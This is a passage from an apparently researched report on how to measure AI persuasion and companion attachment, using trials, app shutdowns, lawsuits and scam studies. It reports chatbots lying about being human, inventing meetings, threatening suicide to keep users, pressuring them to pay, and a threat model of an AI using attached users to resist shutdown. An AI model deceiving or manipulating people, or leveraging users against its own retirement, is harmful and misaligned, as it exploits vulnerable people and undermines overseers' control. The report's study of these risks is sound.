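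The follow-up makes it unlikely that most of the AI's original effect survived, but a small part could have. The original trial's comparison with the control group was uncertain by about 5 pence in either direction, and the follow-up, with fewer people, would be at least as uncertain. If the effect on donations had faded as much as the effect on opinions, about 3 pence would have remained, which was probably too little to detect.

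The AI's effect on opinions, by contrast, was still detectable after a median of ten months. Among the 2,782 people who rated their views again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

How long persuasion needs to last depends on the threat. A company trying to influence an election needs the effect to last until people vote. A scammer needs the victim to agree only until they send the money, and an AI companion can renew its influence every evening.

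Researchers can't estimate the effect of repeated conversations by adding up the effects of single ones. Suppose a weekly conversation moved someone by 12.9 points each time, and each effect faded at a steady rate, leaving 1.9 points after ten months. The total would eventually approach 300 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, and only a trial with repeated conversations can show how much less.

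### Making a financial choice

Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation studies included 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and some of the studies tested investment decisions. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either talked to an AI or read cards, both secretly biased towards one fund, and divided the money again. Finally, they received a small extra bonus, $1 in the US, which they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. They believed that staking it might double it, return it unchanged or halve it.

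People who talked to the AI were more likely to stake their bonus than those who read the cards. Of the three topics Akbulut and colleagues tested, the AI had the most influence on finance and the least on health. In the health studies, participants could spend part of their bonus on a trial of a made-up supplement, and talking to the AI had no detectable effect on whether they did.

Staking the bonus wasn't necessarily a mistake. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a $1 stake would return $1.17 on average. The AI also recommended the stable fund to some participants. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have learned more about the task from a conversation than from cards, which could have made them more confident in their plan. A better test of harmful influence would use a bet that loses on average and tell participants the odds. For example, a $1 stake might have a one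 in four chance of returning $2 and otherwise return nothing.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included options that were clearly worse. Each of their 233 participants considered three scenarios, either about shopping or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. For each scenario, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One of the harmful products resembled an online scam, with a low price, few reviews and only a pre-order page.

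In emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time after talking to an adviser with a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. For shopping, the paper's abstract gives rates of 62.3% and 35.8%, but its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, so the difference was either 27 or 33 percentage points. Both are smaller than the 38 points in Nonalgorithmic's account of the experiment. Giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

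The participants had nothing at stake in these choices, because they were rating options for an imaginary person. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general comments on the shopping advisers, signs of a hidden motive were mentioned by 13% of people with the simpler manipulative adviser and 29% of those whose adviser had the list of tactics. More of them might have acted on their suspicions if their own money had been at risk.

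The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues has the opposite weakness. Its 2,012 participants chose a book, but a sponsored title may be as good as any other, so choosing one isn't evidence of harm. A trial could combine the strengths of both experiments by giving people £10 to buy a product, letting them keep the change, and having the AI promote an option that is worse and more expensive.

Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice included a task in which trusting the AI too much could lose participants money. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. If the researchers had randomly assigned some participants to do the task on the first day instead of the last, they could have tested whether repeated contact made people less careful.

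### Acting on an AI's advice in daily life

Researchers can also find out what people do after they leave the study. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 2,302 UK adults. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked them two weeks later, and that 60% had followed advice on severe problems and high-stakes decisions.

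These people were making decisions about their own lives, so the stakes were more realistic than a £1 bonus. But they may have exaggerated how much they did, and some would have done the same thing without the AI. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people to see a doctor about a sore knee and 40 of them go. If 30 would have gone anyway, the chatbot increased the share who went by only 10 percentage points.

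A team could safely measure an AI's influence on behaviour by having it choose at random between two equally sensible recommendations. It might advise half of a group of lonely participants to phone a friend and the other half to join a local club. If 35% of those advised to join a club did so, and 15% of those advised to phone a friend joined one anyway, the AI's recommendation raised the joining rate by 20 percentage points. The team could run the same test after one conversation and after a month of them to see whether the effect changes.

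### From a small act to a harmful one

| Study | What people did | The most it could cost them | Earlier contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Rated products or ways of coping | Nothing | At least ten turns |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Stayed after saying goodbye | Ten minutes | 5 or 15 minutes |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installed an app | A few minutes | Seven days |
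| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Signed a petition or donated | Their name and email address, or a £4 bonus | About seven minutes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (charity) | Donated | £1 | About ten minutes |
| Akbulut and colleagues (finance) | Staked a bonus | Half of a small bonus | One conversation |
| Akbulut and colleagues (advice) | Accepted impossible suggestions | Part of a bonus | Five days |
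| Luettgau and colleagues | Followed personal advice | Whatever the advice involved | 20 minutes |

Only two of these studies gave people more than one conversation with the AI beforehand, and neither asked them to risk their own money. The proxies also differ from a harmful request in ways that could make an AI look more or less dangerous than it is.

People often give away a windfall more readily than money they already have. Someone who gives away 21 pence of a bonus they have just received is still better off than before they got it. Trials that use such bonuses therefore probably overestimate how easily people would part with their savings. A team could reduce the problem by paying participants at the start of the month and having the AI make its request at the end, when the money has been in their bank accounts for weeks. The team could still refund anything participants gave.

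Participants also know they are in a study, and many will assume the researchers wouldn't let them be harmed. A volunteer might install an app recommended by a study partner but ignore the same suggestion from an unknown number. Others might be more suspicious than usual because they think the request is a test. If one group gets the request from a familiar AI and the other gets the same request from an unfamiliar one, these reactions should affect both groups about equally. The difference between the groups would then be a better estimate of the relationship's effect than either group's compliance rate.

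Most of the proxies involve a single request, whereas romance-baiting scammers start with small requests and work up to larger ones. A victim who has already sent £2,000 may send another £500 in the hope of getting it back, even if they would have refused a request for £2,500 at the beginning. A trial with one request can't detect this, so it may underestimate the danger.

One strategy in the second petition experiment used a kind of escalation. The AI led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge before asking them to sign. This raised signing by 20.6 points, about the same as the average for all eight strategies. But the steps were only words and took a few minutes. To test escalation with money, a team could give everyone £10 and randomly divide them into two groups. In one, the AI would ask for the whole £10 at once. In the other, it would ask for £1, then £2,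 then £3, then £4. Nobody could lose more than £10, and the team could compare how many people in each group gave all of it.

These problems bias the estimate in different directions, so an evaluator can't treat the compliance rate from a proxy as either a minimum or a maximum for real harm. Gressel and colleagues describe their 46% compliance rate as a measure of trust, not a prediction of financial loss.

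An evaluator would learn more by varying the size of the request than by measuring compliance at a single amount. Suppose that 40% of people give £1 to an unfamiliar AI and 45% give it to an AI companion they have known for a month. At £20, the figures might be 5% and 25%. A trial that asked only for £1 would detect the 5-point difference but not the 20-point difference at £20. Extrapolating to thousands of pounds would still require assumptions that a small-stakes trial couldn't test.

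A trial like this would need far more than 22 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% compliance at one price, it would need about 290 people in each group. If the request were for £20 and everyone agreed, the payments would total less than £12,000.

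## Using app changes, shutdowns and usage records

Some people have chosen to talk to the same AI companion every day for a year or more. Researchers can't create such relationships in a trial, but companies often alter or end them, and people's reactions can show how strong the bond was.

### How a natural experiment works

A *natural experiment* is an event outside researchers' control that changes exposure for some people and not others. Researchers look for a change that users didn't choose, find similar people who weren't affected, and compare both groups before and after. Before trusting the result, they check that the two groups had followed similar trends until the change.

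Suppose a companion app sells virtual gifts, and every companion suggests one each month in the same words. On 1 March, a regulator in Country A orders the app to stop its companions from saying that they love or miss the user. Nothing changes in Country B. These are the shares of users who buy the suggested gift:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (new rule from 1 March) | 10% | 11% | 7% |
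| Country B (no change) | 7% | 8% | 9% |

From February to March, the share fell by 4 percentage points in Country A and rose by 1 in Country B. Without the order, the share in Country A would probably have risen by 1 point too. The order's estimated effect is therefore (7 − 11) − (9 − 8) = −5 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

The method compares changes, so it doesn't matter that people in Country A bought more gifts to begin with. But the two groups must have been following the same trend. Here both rose by a point from January to February, which is some evidence that they were, though a real study would check many more months.

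Parallel paths can't rule out a second cause that arrives in March, such as a recession in Country A. Users there might also have stopped buying because they were angry with the company. The researcher could check by looking at purchases that companions never mention, such as colour schemes for the app. If those fell as much, anger would be a more likely explanation than the loss of affection. The researcher should also keep counting everyone who used the app in February, including those who then quit. Otherwise, the March figure will cover only the people who liked the app enough to stay.

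This hypothetical study measures persuasion because it records how people respond to the same request with and without the affection. Published research on real changes to AI companions mostly records what users wrote online.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying users, in every country. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version.

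De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Sadness was the most common emotion afterwards, but the difference between sadness and anger was not statistically significant. The posts therefore don't clearly show whether people were grieving for a partner or angry with the company.

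De Freitas and colleagues compared Replika's removal of the feature with the same weeks of 2022 and with another Replika update in June 2023. French users could not serve as a comparison group because the removal was not limited to Italy. Free users were also unsuitable because many of them said that their companions' personalities had changed too. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point in 2022 and by 4 points after the June update. The reaction was therefore probably not seasonal or a general dislike of updates. But the number of posts per day roughly quadrupled after the removal, so some of the increase in negativity may have come from people who post only when they are upset. Following the same people from January to February would have avoided this problem.

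The researchers also surveyed 101 people recruited from Replika forums, who rated themselves closer to their companion than to a close friend. They felt closer only to a family member. In another survey, 120 users imagined losing Replika and other things, including their favourite app and a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Only a pet scored higher for mourning. Members of fan forums are probably more attached than most users, and these bonds may not form with every chatbot. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that people who used a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

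Replika's decision to restore the feature created a second natural experiment. Someone who joined on 31 January could have the old companion back, while someone who joined on 2 February couldn't, and neither could have known that the date would matter. The company could compare these two groups using sign-up dates and purchase records. The comparison would cover only a few days of sign-ups, because people who joined after the removal had never known the feature. The relationships would be about seven weeks old when the feature returned.

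Distress at losing a companion is a marker of attachment, so the Replika posts are good evidence that some users were attached. They don't show whether those users would have done what their companion asked.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company temporarily restored the old model for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential harms difficult to reduce, according to reporting cited in Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*.

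*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts, including one from a user who wrote of being "in full grief mode" and wishing for a chance to say goodbye. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, but that the main cause of the protest was that users had no choice about the switch. In a larger set of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 15% were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Others dealt with its removal, the campaign itself or trust in OpenAI.

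These percentages describe people who joined a protest, not ChatGPT's users in general. OpenAI could learn more from its own records, because paying users got the model back and free users didn't. The two groups differ in many ways, but a difference-in-differences comparison would still work if their behaviour had been changing in parallel before August.

The campaign is relevant to the threat model in which an AI system relies on users who are attached to it to prevent its shutdown. Users organised to keep a model running, and the company partly gave way. But none of these studies shows that GPT-4o asked for help. To find out whether it influenced the protest, researchers would need users' conversations with it. They could then check whether the model had encouraged people to object, and whether those people were more likely to join in than equally attached users it had not encouraged.

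### Age limits on Character.AI

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them in late November.

Researchers can use an age limit because people just below it closely resemble people just above it. A team could compare users who were 17 years and 10 months old in November with users who had just turned 18. It could also compare 17-year-olds with different birthdays, since one born in January regains access months before one born in June.

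Users who gave false ages would weaken both comparisons. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age. If 40% of 17-year-olds had registered as adults, the ban would have missed them, and the average effect on all 17-year-olds would be 60% of the effect on those it reached. Other 17-year-olds may have moved to a different app.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some teenagers who had used companions to get through hard times described age restrictions as the loss of a way of coping. They could support stronger protection for minors and still want time to adjust. But someone might miss a companion's comfort without being more willing to follow its advice.

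### Pooling many disruptions

A single event could be unusual, so Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, listed 30 shutdowns, removals and restrictions on 19 platforms. For 19 of these events, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each change. They used forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for wider trends.

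Software classified each post by its wording. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The average effect on suicidal expression is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the increase in odds runs from −1% to 25%. The evidence that the type of change mattered is stronger. When a company removed something that users relied on for the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes (10% to 91%).

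The software can't reliably distinguish a person in danger from one who writes that a company has "killed" their companion. Do and colleagues also generally included an event only if it cut off access completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. Their average therefore can't show how much a typical update upsets people.

### Whether loneliness comes first

Loneliness matters for an estimate of AI influence in two ways. If lonely people seek out chatbots, heavy users will include many people who were already vulnerable to a friendly scammer. If chatbots also make people lonelier, they could increase that vulnerability over time.

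Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for both patterns in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months, and 979 completed every survey. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots for social purposes such as conversation or life advice, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

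People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But the second result came from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. The survey therefore gives better evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and house moves, but something they didn't measure, such as a slowly worsening illness, could cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

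*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. All three were measured in that same survey, so chatbots may have displaced human company, or people may have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Replika users' Reddit posts over time with those of other people. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But in interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said they had started using them during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. If the comparison groups weren't going through similar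 troubles, those troubles could explain the difference, rather than Replika.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to search over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection, without anyone reading them. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average across all users would reveal little about the people most likely to become attached.

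Phang and colleagues compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, defined as those who ranked among the top 1,000 users on at least one day. Among the 4,076 survey respondents, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of each group called it a friend. This shows that heavy use and attachment are correlated, but not which came first. The survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the keenest users.

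The observational evidence shows fairly convincingly that lonely people turn to chatbots. It also suggests that chatbots make some people lonelier, but a trial would test this better.

### Pressure to stay and to pay

Surveys rarely record what an AI companion says when a user tries to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats.

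When one woman tried to end the relationship, her AI companion threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her, even though she knew it wasn't a real person. Another woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. A third had to reassure her companion repeatedly that she loved it.

Participants also faced pressure to pay. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. Another participant, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had similar trouble with its family. He said that relating to it helped his mental health and made the $40 he paid worthwhile.

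These accounts show that a companion can use a relationship in ways that benefit the company, but not that the company intended it. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing its role. The study also can't show how common such pressure is or how much extra anyone spent. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* appears to describe the same 16 people, so an evaluator shouldn't count the two papers as independent evidence.

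Several participants said they turned to their companions when they felt low or alone, and some found comfort in them. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show whether the relationships made participants lonelier in the long run.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can test the effects of an existing habit by paying randomly chosen people to give it up for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tried this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Because the one-day group also had to avoid AI assistants, the two groups' experiences were more alike than if that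 group had carried on as usual.

Going without AI for two weeks rather than one day reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD (p = 0.03) and increased how often people met others in person by 0.18 SD. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

This is better evidence than the surveys provide that chatbot use can make people lonelier, though the effect is small. But people knew which group they were in and may have expected to become more sociable. The 14-day group could also earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71, which may explain why 86% of the first group and 74% of the second completed the final survey. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

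About 81% of those who finished in the 14-day group abstained completely. Dividing 0.10 by 0.81 gives a rough complier effect of 0.12 SD. This probably overstates the effect, because the calculation treats someone who sent one message on day 12 as never having stopped.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, while the time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. That could mean habits build up over months, or that early adopters differ from later ones, since the researchers didn't randomly assign account age.

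Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and no trial appears to have paid users of AI companions to stop using them. Earlier research on social media offers a model for measuring an influence on people's opinions by taking it away. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time with friends and family and felt slightly better. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues.

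A trial with companion users could do the same. Before the break, participants would list the plans, purchases and opinions their companion had encouraged. Afterwards, the researchers would check which ones the 14-day group had dropped more often than the one-day group. If the groups did not differ, the companion might have had little influence, or its influence might outlast a two-week break.

A team could offer users randomly chosen sums, such as $20, $60 or $200, to take a break from their companion, and record how many accept each one. The acceptance rates would give a rough estimate of the attachment's value in money, and the larger sums would help recruit even the most attached users, whom a trial with smaller payments would miss. The team would also have to take care of participants, because some users have reacted very badly to losing a companion. It could warn them well in advance,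 tell them exactly when the companion will return, and let them end the break at any time.

### Offering protection at random

A company can also offer a protective feature to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. For example, it might offer a random half of its 20,000 users a setting that makes them wait 24 hours before buying anything their companion suggests. Suppose 30% of those offered the setting turn it on, and average monthly spending is $11.40 in that half and $12.00 in the other. The offer reduced monthly spending by $0.60 per person, which is the intent-to-treat effect. For those who used the setting because of the offer, the average reduction was $0.60 ÷ 0.30, or $2.00 a month.

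That $2.00 is an estimate of spending that depended on the pressure of the moment. To see whether the spending also depended on the relationship, the company could compare the delay's effect on new users with its effect on people who had used the app for a year. It could also test the same delay on purchases that companions don't suggest. If spending on those fell just as much, the pressure probably didn't come from the companion's suggestion.

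Nobody in this experiment gets a more manipulative product than the one they already have. The company could offer the setting to everyone after the trial, or earlier if it turns out to prevent serious losses. It could also randomise the order in which users receive a feature it plans to launch anyway. A university partner would need approval from its review board, though a company working alone often wouldn't.

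In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, Kim and colleagues tested one protective measure by ending an immersive AI interaction either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. A similar trial could test whether warning users about a companion's sales tactics makes them less likely to buy.

### What company records could show

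An AI companion company has records of when each user joined, what the companion said to them and what they bought in the app. A researcher could use these records to find out whether people become more willing to pay as a relationship gets longer.

Comparing the share of users who buy something in January and December would be misleading, because many users leave in between. The researcher should compare the people who stayed with their own behaviour in January. Suppose 1,000 people join a companion app in January, and 50 of them (5%) buy something that month. By December only 200 are left, and 40 of them (20%) buy something. If the same 40 people also bought something in January, the share quadrupled only because the others left, and nobody became more willing to pay.

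Even if those 200 did spend more by December, they might have had a pay rise or discovered better features. Records of past experiments would help, because companies often test different prices and messages on random groups of users. Suppose that, compared with a plain advertisement, a personal appeal from the companion raised purchases by 1 percentage point among new users and by 6 points among people who had used the app for a year. That would suggest that long relationships make a companion more persuasive, although people who stay for a year might have been more responsive from the start.

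The company's records wouldn't show money that a user sent to a scammer or borrowed from a relative. To study harm outside the app, researchers would have to link the records to surveys or bank data, with the users' consent.

Outside researchers usually can't get this data. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a Carnegie Mellon team is working with court documents and simulated users because chatbot conversations are private and large collections are hard to obtain. The MIT researchers who studied ChatGPT partnered with OpenAI. Such partnerships can protect privacy, as the automated analysis did, but the company decides which questions outsiders may ask.

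Users can also share their own data. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey gave the researchers their ChatGPT usage records. In Britain and the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to a researcher. But people who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. For example, someone ashamed of how much they have spent on a companion may be the least willing to share.

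## Drawing conclusions from scams, lawsuits and incident reports

Company records rarely cover what users do outside an app, so evaluators have to turn to police complaints, lawsuits and news stories. These describe people emptying retirement accounts, quitting jobs and travelling to meet someone who doesn't exist. No ethics board would let a trial cause these losses. But these sources include only cases where someone complained, sued or talked to a reporter, and they have no control group.

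### Reading a single case

An evaluator can work through a case in four steps:

1. Establish what the system wrote, from the full conversation if possible.
2. Establish what the person did and when. A message can't have caused a decision that came before it.
3. List what else could explain the decision, such as illness, debt or an earlier plan.
4. Check who is making each claim and what they stand to gain from it.

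It also matters whether a claim is an allegation, a court finding or part of a transcript. An allegation is one side's account, and lawyers write it to win the case. A court finding is a judge's or jury's decision on a disputed fact after hearing the evidence. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not why the person acted, and whoever supplies it may have left parts out.

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue fell on his way to the train and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the chat transcripts, which came from his family. The chatbot had expressed romantic feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was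 real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address and a door code.

The main alternative explanation is his health. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. This helps explain why he believed the chatbot, but not why he set out for a city where, according to his wife, he no longer knew anyone. He would probably not have gone without the invitation, though most healthy people who received it would probably have stayed at home.

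The family blames Meta's design, and Meta declined to comment on the death. Besides the family's transcripts, there is evidence from a Reuters reporter, who chatted with Meta's personas four months after the death and found that they still suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real people.

The whole conversation was only about a thousand words long, so the case is weak evidence about influence that builds over months. It is better evidence of how a lie about identity can affect a confused person.

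A search for more sources might turn up entries in two incident databases. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), which includes an AI-generated summary, describes the death as a direct consequence of the system's outputs. The AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* is more cautious, using words like "reportedly" and "allegedly". Neither adds a new witness, so the three accounts still amount to one case.

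### Travel, jobs and debts

Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, had much longer contact with a chatbot. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) recounts that she was using ChatGPT for her scripts in the spring of 2025 when it began to describe past lives it said they had shared. She was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day. It told her that her soulmate would meet her near a beach just before sunset on 27 April. She dressed up and went, but nobody came. The chatbot apologised but later resumed its promises, and she followed them to a Los Angeles bookstore at the time it gave her, 3:14 p.m. on 24 May.

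The evidence that the chatbot caused these trips is strong. NPR saw transcripts in which the chatbot named the place and date in advance. Small already believed in past lives and hoped for a partner, which may be why the story appealed to her, but neither explains why she went to that beach on that evening. CBS News quotes another part of the transcript, in which she doubted that the soulmate existed and the chatbot insisted that the soulmate was real. Small says she never asked for role-play, which only the complete conversation could confirm.

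Her second trip is most relevant to long-horizon influence, because she might not have given a stranger another chance after a first promise failed so badly. Her bond with the chatbot could explain why she went back, but her hope of finding a wife could too. The trips also cost her little money.

Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker, lost far more. According to AFP's *'I applied to be pope'*, he asked ChatGPT to play a character from his novel and came to see it as "a digital girlfriend" called Eva. He talked to it for up to five hours a night, quit his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app that would share Eva with the world. He now faces selling the family home to cover his debts.

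AFP saw transcripts in which the chatbot hinted that it was conscious, but the article quotes none in which it told him to quit or to hire anyone. His doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, though he doubts the diagnosis because the first signs usually appear earlier in life. A manic episode can bring sleepless nights, grand projects and reckless spending, so it could have caused both the long conversations and the debts. The chatbot could also have set off or worsened the episode. To find out whether the episode or the long conversations came first, an evaluator could compare the chat logs with bank statements and with what his wife and friends noticed at the time.

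Hannah Madden's case involves the most direct financial advice, but the public evidence for it is weaker. Tech Justice Law, which filed the lawsuit on her behalf, alleges in *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that ChatGPT exploited her interest in new-age religion, pushed her to quit her job, and encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards because "divine forces" would wipe out the debt. If the full transcripts bear out these allegations, the case will show that a chatbot recommended the acts that ruined her.

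Rulings in such cases can look more informative than they are. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped Madden's case with eleven others and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate lawsuit because the state proceedings might not settle every issue in it. Both judges decided how the courts would handle the cases, not whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

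Lawsuits may still become the best source of transcripts, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in another case that April, a judge gave OpenAI about a week to provide a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who says he stalked her. Once both sides have the same complete logs, neither can mislead the court by quoting selectively.

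One well-documented case can establish that something happens and how. The Wongbandue and Small cases show that a chatbot can invent a person, name a meeting place and get someone to go there. But such cases, however many there are, can't show what share of users would go, or how many of those who ruined themselves would have done so without a chatbot.

### The scam industry as a human parallel

Romance-baiting scams provide many more cases in which people paid large sums after weeks or months of friendly messages. Gressel and colleagues still give the best account of how these scams work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

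In the Hook stage, workers ask targets about their jobs, families, daily schedules and investment experience, and their team drops those who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. A worker starts building trust only after this screening, in the long Line stage. A senior operator then takes over in the Sinker stage to extract the money.

Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one Myanmar division worked on the Hook and Line. They pieced together the division's structure from insiders' accounts, including floor plans drawn by trafficking victims, and confirmed the staffing numbers with its personnel department. Other divisions may differ.

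The interviews are good evidence about methods, since the workers were describing what they had typed themselves, but poorer evidence about success rates. Most of the interviewees had handed over their targets before any payment, and five victims are far too few to show what share of targets pay.

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to draft and translate messages, and to make their own drafts sound as if an upper-class professional had written them. Fewer than 35% described more advanced trials, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models.

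These scams are no longer a purely human comparison for AI persuasion, because a victim in 2025 may have grown fond of messages that ChatGPT wrote and a trafficked worker chose to send.

The parallel with AI companions is also imperfect. Scam victims believe they are texting a human being, while most users of a companion app know they aren't. The early winnings on the fake trading platform also help persuade victims. A person might invest £20,000 because they love the scammer, because they have seen a £500 profit, or both. The scams show that the combination persuades people, but not how much of the effect comes from attachment.

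### Reported and unreported losses

The official figures come mainly from complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance fraud, 38% more than in 2024, and $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

Neither figure measures romance-baiting, which could fall under either heading. Many victims of cryptocurrency fraud answered an advertisement or joined an investment group without forming a close relationship. The FBI also labelled 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. That label covers every type of crime in the report, and victims would probably not know if a scammer had used ChatGPT to polish the messages they received.

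Large losses in romance scams don't prove that a relationship is needed to produce them. The 23,159 romance complaints average about $40,100 in losses. The average is about $44,700 for technical-support fraud, in which a caller typically pretends that the victim's computer or account is in danger. An evaluator therefore can't treat the whole $40,100 as the effect of a relationship. The comparison doesn't show that the relationship adds nothing, though, because the two kinds of scam may attract different victims.

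Many victims never complain, and some don't know they are victims. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not realised they were being scammed. One was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account, and another was going to sell her house. The FBI found these people partly through other complaints, so the 78% may not hold for all victims.

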